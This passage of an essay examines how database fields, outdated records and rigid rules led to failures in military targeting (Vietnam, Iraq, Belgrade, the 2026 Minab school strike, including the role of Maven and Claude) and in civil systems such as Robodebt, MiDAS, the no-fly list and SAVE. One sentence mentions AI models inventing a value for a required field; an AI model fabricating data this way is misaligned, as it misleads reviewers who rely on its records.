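Armies keep databases of enemy forces, attacks and buildings. After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes work out which entry was wrong and who already had the correct information. In two American cases, from Vietnam and Iraq, officials defined a category in a way that excluded people or events from the count. In two others, in Belgrade and in the Iranian city of Minab, the military bombed a building after relying on outdated records.

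### Who counts as the enemy

An *order of battle* is a list of the enemy's forces and their strength. In 1967 the American military command in Saigon kept one for the Communist forces in South Vietnam. The United States was fighting a war of attrition, so the total enemy strength was one of the main measures of whether it was winning.

The list had a line for the part-time village militia (the self-defence and secret self-defence forces), but its figure was old. After studying captured documents, Sam Adams and other CIA analysts concluded that the militia was much larger, and that the total for the whole list was nearer to 500,000 than to the official figure of about 300,000. The military's own analysts also reached a higher figure for the militia.

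The command then proposed to take the militia off the list. It argued, reasonably, that adding them to regular soldiers produced a total that was hard to interpret, because many were elderly, female or very young, few had proper weapons, and they rarely left their villages. CIA analysts replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps that killed and wounded American soldiers. The army also counted dead militia among the enemy killed, so with the militia off the list it would be subtracting people from a total that didn't include them.

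The command also worried about press coverage. In August 1967 its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The command had been giving reporters a figure of about 299,000, and Abrams expected them to draw a gloomy conclusion from the new figure however the command explained it.

The CIA gave way in September. The national intelligence estimate that followed in November put the enemy's military strength at 223,000 to 248,000. That total excluded the militia, so officials had to read the text to learn about it. The text cited documents suggesting that the militia had about 150,000 members in early 1966, but said that the evidence did not support a current figure.

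This was an unusual case of a missing field, because the people who removed it knew exactly what it had contained. Listing the militia separately from the total for soldiers would have met the command's stated objection and preserved the information. But it would not have solved Abrams's problem with the press, so the command would probably have resisted that design too. The extra line also probably would not have changed the war. When Communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive of early 1968, regular units and guerrillas did most of the fighting, and both were still on the list.

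Another American system in the same war had a merged category. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay on the history of targeting, describes Operation Igloo White, which scattered 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to find supply convoys. The sensors could detect a vibration but could not tell a truck from an ox cart. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Nobody could have discovered this from the sensor data alone, but the CIA had a separate estimate of how many trucks there were.

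### What counts as an attack

In December 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel set up at the urging of Congress, reported that the Americans were seriously undercounting violence in Iraq. It said the standard for recording attacks "acts as a filter to keep events out of reports and databases". The murder of an Iraqi did not necessarily count as an attack. The database also left out sectarian assaults whose source nobody could determine, and roadside bombs, rockets and mortars that hurt no American personnel.

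The panel gave the example of one day in July 2006, when the official count was 93 attacks or significant acts of violence. A careful review of that day's reports found about 1,100 acts of violence.

The information existed in reports that someone could read, but officials who relied on the database saw only the events that met the definition. The rule about sectarian assaults worked like a required field for the attacker, so the database left out any assault whose attacker nobody could identify. The AI models that invented a value for a required field at least left an entry that a reviewer could question.

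Commanders who want to know how much danger their own troops face might reasonably leave violence among Iraqis out of their count. A consistent filter can also show a trend even if it misses most events. But the mix of violence was changing, with sectarian killing rising sharply after the bombing of a major Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006. Suppose attacks on American troops stay at 90 a day while killings of Iraqis by unknown attackers rise from 200 to 1,000. The database would show 90 a day throughout, so both its total and its trend would be misleading.

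A different schema would have changed what officials saw. It could have given every violent incident an entry, allowed "unknown" for the attacker, and recorded who was hurt. Officials could then have used the same data to measure either the danger to American troops or the violence as a whole. Whether policy would have changed is harder to judge, since anyone in Washington could read about the killings in a newspaper. The panel evidently thought the definition suited the people using it. It complained that officials were collecting information in a way that "minimizes its discrepancy with policy goals", and recommended immediate changes to how they collected it.

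The comparison is limited because the panel published figures for only one day. Some of the gap also reflects a change of definition, since an "act of violence" is a broader unit than an "attack", though the panel's point was that the definition affects the count.

### The embassy that had moved

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. The headquarters was the only target the CIA nominated during the war.

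Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer in that war, analyses the error in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). As Baker summarises the account, analysts had a street address for the arms agency but no coordinates. They estimated its position from three outdated maps and picked a building 440 metres away, which was the Chinese embassy. The embassy had recently moved there, and the State Department knew about the move, but the military's facilities database still lacked the new location.

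The database had a suitable field for an embassy's location, but the entry was out of date, and the database was not linked to what the State Department knew. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because "our workforce has been spread thin". Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues recalled his remark in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (*New York Times*, 2026).

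According to Lindsay, the several reviews didn't help because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this *circular reporting*, in which the supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while repeating a single error. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a wrong location if they check it independently. The chance that all three miss it is then one in eight. If the second and third reviewers only confirm that the paperwork agrees with the first review, the chance rises to one in two, but the target folder contains three approvals either way.

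On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters to express doubts. Headquarters asked specifically about *collateral damage*, meaning harm to civilians near the target, and the analyst could not put a concern into words. The analyst apparently suspected that this was the wrong building, which the question, though sensible, did not cover. The strike went ahead. Similarly, the agent at Mill Lane had a good reason to flag a building, but none of its four menu options matched that reason.

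A provenance field might have saved the embassy. If every review had to state where its coordinates came from, the third reviewer would have seen that all the paperwork relied on the same old maps. But no field could supply the embassy's new address, which someone had to transfer from the State Department.

Habit probably mattered as much as format. In a later study of special operations targeting in Iraq, Lindsay found that a target became harder to question once it was on a PowerPoint slide, and harder still as its folder grew. There were more procedures for developing a target than for checking that work. The Belgrade slide looked as well vetted as the slides for hundreds of other targets that NATO had struck without incident.

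### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from video, open sources and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. Hundreds of pupils are believed to have been in the building when news of the bombing arrived. One father picked up his son, drove to a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

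Published counts of the dead mostly fall between 156 and 182. The local prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. The higher figures come from Iranian state media, but reports differ on who is included. AP gives 168 as the state media's figure for everyone killed, while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives it as the number of children alone, plus 14 teachers.

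A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the neighbouring base explained the damage. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile hit its intended target, and the error was in what the Americans believed about the building.

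The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Bloomberg had reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." By June, the military had acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, but it had not officially admitted harming civilians (Airwars, 2026).

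Nearly everything known about the databases therefore comes from unnamed officials. Much of the coverage also summarises other outlets' sources, so counting every article as a separate confirmation would be the mistake that Lindsay described in the Belgrade case.

### What the military's records said about the building

The school had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. In satellite images, Barnes and colleagues found that watchtowers near the building were gone, that the school had three public entrances, and that someone had painted the walls blue and pink and a sports field on the asphalt. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

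The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps records of foreign military facilities in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report in the *Los Angeles Times*, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule.

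In 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. Its review was mainly about MARS, the replacement, and found that the DIA needed a comprehensive plan for involving the system's future users, which is much the same problem as deciding who gets a say in a schema.

People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school as a military target when the data reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had not been among the DIA's top priorities, which may help explain why nobody had updated the entry.

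The database's schema could probably have recorded the Minab site as a school, but the entry was out of date. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected sites, and schools are one of the categories on them. Military experts also told the news site Semafor that a target identified as a school would have come off the target list (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

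The schema may still have been at fault if the database treated the compound as a single facility. In that case, the record needed to be split in two when the new fence went up, and updating a value would not have been enough. It is unclear from the published reports whether the database did this. Albergotti's sources thought the whole compound had probably been on the target list for years, whereas the *New York Times* account describes a label on the school building itself.

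### The note from 2019

A US official told AP that an American intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that intelligence and military staffs did not share the discovery widely enough. The people developing targets did not know that the building was a school.

According to The Decoder, again citing the *Los Angeles Times*, the technical reason was that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database. Others looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

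The analyst's note was an unlinked source, almost exactly like the childcare licence at Mill Lane. A database relation between an analyst's observation and the facility it concerns would have let the note appear beside the label "military", showing that somebody disagreed with the label without overwriting it.

The note was also not the only way to find the school.

| Source | What it showed | What reportedly happened |
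|---|---|---|
| DIA target coding | A military target | Central Command used the DIA's data to create coordinates |
| Satellite images from 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance | The database entry did not change |
| Analyst's note from 2019 | A school | It stayed in an unlinked tool |
| Google Maps and Iranian business listings | A school | Nobody searched, according to Baker |
| Warnings in the target databases | Old information that needed checking | Commanders bypassed them |

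### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The last row makes it harder to blame the database. In July, CNN reported that the military's databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets was badly outdated, and that senior commanders ignored the warnings and approved strikes. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

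The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells CNN's report, says the alerts were part of the platform where analysts develop targets. Yuan (2026), covering the same report in Chinese for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the ones that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were still old when the war began.

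The schema therefore worked in part, since it could represent the age of an entry and the database displayed a warning. The people in charge saw that warning, or had every chance to, and went ahead. Doctrine also provided for target vetting, an optional check in which analysts confirm the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for these targets.

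The wording of a warning may still have mattered. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 targets on a list carry a warning that their data is old, and that the list includes two schools, both among those 800. The warning would raise a commander's estimate of the chance that a given target is a school only from 0.2% to 0.25%. A warning on most of the list gives the commander reason to worry about the list as a whole, but almost no reason to worry about Minab in particular. A note reading "analyst identified this building as a school, 2019" would have singled it out.

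These numbers are invented, and the real share of entries with warnings is not public, but they illustrate how the two failures could have combined. Commanders willing to bypass a general warning about old data might well have stopped at a specific one about children. If they had obeyed the general warning, someone would have looked at a recent image and probably seen the playground, even without the 2019 note.

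If the reports are accurate, either a link to the analyst's tool or a proper check of old entries would probably have prevented the strike. Database design contributed to the failure but doesn't fully explain it. A stricter design could have locked old entries until someone entered the date of a new check. Commanders in a hurry could also have waived the lock, but the record would at least have shown who waived it.

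The investigation may not answer these questions. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July, citing three sources, that leaders had put off ordering the standard intelligence review for months. That review helps determine what happened in such cases.

### Whether AI made the error more likely

Commentators began blaming AI within days of the strike. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues describe a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Officials told Barnes and colleagues in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

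The former military officials and other sources who spoke to Albergotti blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes at the site or failed to record them. They said the base would have been a *deliberate target*, which the military selects long in advance, while its AI tools mostly help with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

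That explains well how the false entry came to exist, but less well why it survived until February 2026. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would also have looked at targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who spotted an anomaly could then have asked for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but reviewers who saw only the outdated information had little reason to ask.

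Baker agrees that the argument about Claude is a distraction, and blames Maven itself. *Kill Chain* argues that an organisation with formal rules still needs people to interpret them and notice when a case does not fit its category. The organisation can't openly admit this, because its authority rests on appearing to follow the rules. People therefore interpret the rules unofficially, in meetings, delays and arguments, which look like waste to anyone trying to speed up the process. Maven kept the official steps, as columns that a target moves across on a screen, but removed the opportunities to argue. Baker calls the result an encoded bureaucracy, and writes that it breaks down instead of adapting.

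Baker offers some evidence about speed. Operators used to work across eight or nine separate systems, which Maven put behind one interface. By 2024, the stated goal in army exercises was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which gives each person on a team of 20 about 72 seconds per decision. But this was a goal for exercises, and nobody has said publicly how long anyone spent on the Minab entry.

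A study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports the view that slower review catches mistakes. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that British officers in the air operations centre reconsidered risks more methodically than their American colleagues. British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules on what they could attack, so Fyfe's comparison can't show how much of the difference came from their caution.

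Two of the cases above count against Baker's argument. The slow, manual reviews before the Belgrade strike involved many people, yet all repeated the same error. The reports about bypassed warnings, which appeared months after the essay, are harder to reconcile with it. Baker describes "a bureaucracy that runs exactly as written", but the written procedure at Minab apparently called for someone to recheck the entry, and senior people overrode it. Baker could fairly answer that the same demand for speed produced both the software and the override.

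The most direct evidence about AI's role is Bloomberg's report of September 2026, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

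This fits with most of what Semafor's sources said. People left the wrong label in the records, and Maven passed it on as a recommendation. The two accounts differ over whether the software then made people less likely to question the label. Bloomberg's sources were probably better placed to judge this, since they had seen the internal review and Semafor published less than three weeks after the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems can amplify and institutionalise failures they did not create.

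The mechanism would be the same as in Belgrade. If Maven relied on the DIA's label, its recommendation was no evidence that the label was right. An officer who took the recommendation as a second opinion would have counted the same old entry twice. Officers could have discovered this only by asking where the recommendation came from, and the faster they worked through the list, the less time they had to ask.

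Staff cuts may have removed another check. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply cut the office responsible for such work, and a former branch chief there, Wes Bryant, told AP that this stopped its updates to the no-strike lists. Bryant also said the lists were well known to be out of date before the cuts. The American military has also made comparable mistakes without these tools. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

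Some targeting experts want more automation as a result of Minab. They told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare military targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check has an advantage over another review of the target folder because the people who add schools to a public map don't copy them from MIDB. But the military would have to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom request AI features for preventing civilian harm, and so don't get them. The military would also have to leave time for someone to review the mismatches before the missiles launch.

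## Have fields and forms caused errors in benefits, watchlists and citizenship checks?

Civil agencies make similar mistakes, and the evidence is often better because the people they harm can sue and auditors can read the files. In each of the four cases below, a court, a public inquiry or a state auditor examined what the agency did. The agencies applied fixed rules to records or passed an entry from one office to the next, rather than relying on a language model, but an AI agent reading the same fields would have lacked the same facts.

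### A year's pay divided by 26

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the social security agency sets each payment accordingly. The tax office needs only their total earnings for the year. In 2015 the government began comparing the two sets of figures to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later investigated the scheme, which became known as Robodebt.

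When the tax office's total looked too high, the agency asked the person to explain, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the agency used *income averaging*, which spread the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. The person was entitled to the full A$600 while out of work, but earnings of A$1,000 would have reduced that to A$200. The agency therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,200 in total, although the person reported everything correctly and owes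 nothing.

Other people could have the same annual total and really owe money.

| Person | Earned per fortnight on benefits | Earned per fortnight off benefits | Annual total | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, then claimed | A$0 | A$2,000 | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Worked all year, declared nothing | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Worked only while claiming, declared nothing | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |

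Nobody can tell these people apart using only the annual total, just as nobody could tell 14 Mill Lane from the depot using only their building records. Averaging gives the right debt for the second person, whose earnings happened to be even, but the debt it gives for the third person is one-third less than they owe.

The annual figure was fine for calculating tax. The social security agency also had the claimant's own fortnightly reports, which were more detailed, and averaging replaced them with a cruder estimate. The agency had some reason to distrust the reports, since people like the second and third do exist. But the mismatch did not show when the person had earned the money, so it could only justify asking.

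Robodebt ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and broke the law on how to calculate income. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

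Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals during the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one claimant's win did little to help others. The government settled a class action in 2020 and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator.

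Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes describes being startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. Fixing the income field would not have corrected most of those failures.

### How a discrepancy became fraud in Michigan

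The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many fraud findings without human involvement.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that when it received conflicting information about an important fact, its MiDAS system could stop the person's payments and open an issue that established an overpayment and, where applicable, a fraud penalty. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment. MiDAS also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict.

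An employer's account and a claimant's account can conflict because someone lied, because the employer entered the wrong date, or because the claimant reported take-home pay instead of gross pay. Fraud requires intent to mislead, and neither account has a field for intent. The agency could learn about it only from the questionnaire or a conversation.

Claimants who later sued in federal court said the questionnaire asked whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, and why they had believed they were entitled to them. Neither question covered whether the employer's figures were right, and the second is awkward to answer for someone who was entitled. The claimants also said that the agency found fraud by default when people missed the ten-day deadline, and that it often sent the questionnaire to online accounts that people had stopped using.

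In the same lawsuit, the claimants alleged that Michigan's MiDAS also averaged income, spreading the wages employers reported for each quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $300 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the seven on benefits.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that the 93% covers findings the computer made. The agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people. Government Technology reports that the agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings that involved people, and that their error rate was lower but still significant. Staff may have received different kinds of cases from those the computer decided alone, so the difference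 in error rates doesn't show exactly how much they helped. But the errors that remained suggest that adding a person was not enough to fix the process.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone would exaggerate the problem, but the state's own review had almost the same result. Many others never appealed. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which made them miss the deadline. The auditor's April 2016 report also called on the agency to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

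In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the false findings.

### A form that meant the opposite

In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form that nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student in construction engineering at Stanford University, for several terrorist watchlists. The government has never publicly explained the nomination. Kelley did not intend to put her on the no-fly list.

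The form listed several screening databases. According to Courthouse News, the instruction was "It is recommended the subject NOT be entered into the following". Ticking a box therefore meant recommending that the person be kept off that list. Kelley read the instruction the other way round, so the form recorded the opposite of what he wanted.

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim, who was using a wheelchair, tried to board a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. Police handcuffed and detained her. The authorities later let her fly, but the State Department then revoked her student visa, and she still could not return to the United States when the case went to trial, according to Midpage's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*.

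Officials who looked Ibrahim up after November 2004 saw that an FBI agent had listed her. The listing looked the same as a correct one, and they had no reason to think the agent had meant something else. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (Alsup, 2014), the judge compared such information to a bad credit report, because it spreads through the government's connected databases and is very hard to remove. The copies can then seem to confirm one another, as the reviews did before the Belgrade strike.

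Kelley could have cleared this up in a minute, but he learned of the mistake only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, according to Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014). That was about nine years after he filled in the form. Most of the delay came from secrecy and litigation. The government did not tell people whether they were on the list, so Ibrahim had no ordinary way to see or correct the entry. She sued in 2006. The trial court twice dismissed claims, and each time an appeals court revived some of them. In April 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder tried to block the case by claiming that the information she wanted was a state secret. LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014) reports that the case took seven years of litigation and $3.8 million worth of lawyers' time.

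By the trial, the government had conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat to aviation or national security. It continued to refuse her entry even after finding and correcting the error in her listing, according to *Obama DOJ's New Abuse of State Secrets Privilege Revealed* (2014), an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

None of the four ways a fact can fail to reach a reviewer quite covers this case. The no-fly field existed and Kelley's entry was simply wrong from the start. The form's designer could have made the mistake less likely by asking which lists the person *should* go on, or by adding a last line for the agent to confirm, such as "This person will not be able to board a plane". But the instruction was there for Kelley to read, and a clearer form would not have shortened the nine years. (Auditors have also found unsupported entries in police gang databases, as a later section describes.)

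### Citizenship records that nobody updated

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a service for checking a person's citizenship or immigration status. For decades, government agencies used it to check immigrants who applied for benefits, one at a time, usually with a DHS-issued immigration number. In May 2025, the Trump administration connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans. It also let states upload whole voter lists.

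Each person's Social Security file has a citizenship code. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) lists the possible values: "A" for a US citizen, "B" to "F" for various kinds of non-citizen and "other", or blank.

Consider a hypothetical woman who got her Social Security number as a foreign student, with code "E", and became a citizen ten years later. DHS handles naturalisation, so its records include her new status. But she has no duty to tell the Social Security Administration until she wants a replacement card or claims a benefit, so the "E" stays. If her state then checks its voters through SAVE, the process goes like this:

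1. The state uploads her name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. SAVE finds her Social Security file, which has the old "E".
3. If the state or the Social Security file can supply her DHS number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. If those do not confirm that she is a citizen, an analyst looks into the case by hand. This should usually turn up her naturalisation.
4. If neither can supply the number, the automatic search stops. SAVE asks the state for the number, which election offices probably don't have, or the state has to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

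So the "E" is out of date, and without the DHS number her naturalisation record is left unlinked. The court's list of the fields Social Security returns includes no date for the citizenship code, so an official cannot tell whether an "E" was recorded last month or 20 years ago.

DHS warned in internal privacy documents from July and September 2025 that inaccuracies in the Social Security data could lead to false results. Texas nevertheless ran its list of 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 as potential non-citizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

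*Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes the case of Anthony Nel, one of the people flagged. Nel came from South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. Texas sent him a letter telling him to prove his citizenship, and removed him from the voter rolls when he did not respond in time. He later renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and got his registration back. Because this was a renewal, another part of the federal government had presumably already accepted his citizenship.

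In Travis County, which includes Austin, an investigation found that 25% of the people SAVE had flagged had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute this figure in court. The share who were citizens may be higher, because others may not yet have proved their citizenship. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that a later examination of SAVE found that 22% of those flagged were citizens.

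The government told the Supreme Court that the new SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300. If 22% of the people flagged were citizens, that would be about 6,300 citizens, but this is a rough guess. In September the plaintiffs complained that the government still had not released an error rate.

The Department of Justice replied in its *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) that SAVE never reports that someone is not a citizen. It said SAVE reports only whether the federal government can confirm citizenship, and the states decide what to do next. The department also argued that the old version was worse because it could not check people without a DHS number, which natural-born citizens don't have. This is a fair point about coverage, since most natural-born citizens now get a quick confirmation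 that SAVE could not give before.

The argument about what SAVE asserts depends on whether a missing confirmation means "unknown" (the open-world assumption) or "false" (the closed-world assumption). The government says an unconfirmed voter's citizenship is unknown. But one Texas voter gave the court a document stating that SAVE records showed the voter was *not* a citizen. At some point before the document reached the voter, "we cannot confirm this" had become "this is false". DHS's template agreement makes this mistake easier because it gives states the same instruction after every result other than "U.S. citizen", which is to contact the voter for proof.

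In June 2026 the district court ruled the new system unlawful, mainly because it disclosed Social Security records without authority and the agencies had skipped the required public notice. The court described the data as unreliable but did not decide the plaintiffs' separate claims about accuracy. On 25 September the Supreme Court put the ruling on hold during the appeal, with three justices dissenting. This allowed the administration to use the new system again.

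### What a reviewer could have caught from the screen

| Case | What the screen could show | What it could not show | What would have settled the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefits for half the year, and a large annual income | When the person earned the money | Payslips, or a call to the employer |
| MiDAS | Two accounts that conflict | Which one was right, and whether anyone meant to mislead | A conversation with the claimant and the employer |
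| Ibrahim | A no-fly listing | The agent's actual intention | The original form and a call to the agent |
| SAVE | A voter whose citizenship SAVE did not confirm | A later naturalisation | A passport or certificate, sometimes already on file elsewhere |

In Robodebt and MiDAS, a reviewer could have seen from the screen that the agency didn't have the right answer, even though the screen didn't show what that answer was. If a claimant had spent half a year on benefits, a reviewer had reason to doubt that the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Likewise, a Michigan caseworker with two conflicting dates could see the conflict but no evidence of a lie. The reviewer only needed to reject the conclusion so that somebody could ask for the payslip.

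An airline clerk or visa officer who saw Ibrahim's listing could not have spotted the error, because nothing about the listing looked doubtful. Only Kelley was likely to catch the error from the form alone, just before he submitted it.

SAVE falls in between. An election official could know that Social Security codes go out of date and treat every flag as unconfirmed. The official could then check whether the state already had proof of citizenship before writing to the voter. That check would have spared at least a quarter of the people flagged in Travis County from getting a letter.

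Three of the agencies asked people for the missing fact but treated a failure to reply as an answer. Australians who sent no payslips got a debt calculated from averaged income. Michigan claimants who missed the deadline got a fraud finding, according to their lawsuit. Texas voters who sent no proof of citizenship within 30 days lost their registration. People fail to answer letters for many reasons, including a change of address, so a missing reply is another null with several meanings. An agency has to do something about people who never reply, but it could look for other evidence first or record the case as unresolved.

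### Schema, policy or staffing?

In all three cases, the schema left out information, and policy filled the gap with the assumption least favourable to the person affected. A different policy could have prevented much of the harm without changing the database. If the Australian agency had raised debts only when it had evidence for each fortnight, the annual totals would have done little harm. If Michigan had asked caseworkers to resolve conflicts, most of the false fraud findings would probably not have happened. Texas could have kept people like Nel on the rolls until it had positive evidence that they were not citizens, though it would then also have kept any non-citizens who ignored the letter.

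Better data would have prevented some of these errors even if the policies had stayed the same. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, under a system phased in from 2018. If the agency had had such figures for the earlier years, it would rarely have needed to average, and most of the false debts would not have arisen even under the same harsh rules. An up-to-date citizenship code would have protected naturalised voters in Texas. Better data would have helped less in Michigan, because wage records cannot establish intent. In Ibrahim's case, a better form might have prevented the mistake, but policy caused the nine-year delay.

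The evidence on understaffing is weaker. In a September 2014 report on Michigan, the consulting firm CSG found that cases carried over from the old computer system took up a third of the agency's workload, and it expected the backlog to continue. Overwork is a plausible reason for the agency to have left fraud findings to a computer, but Michigan also added to the workload by choosing to let the computer review cases from as far back as 2007. Australia proposed Robodebt as a budget measure, so the plan included sparing staff the work of checking each debt. Hiring more people there would have helped only if the agency had also let them contact employers before sending out the debts.

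## When does a schema help reviewers notice more?

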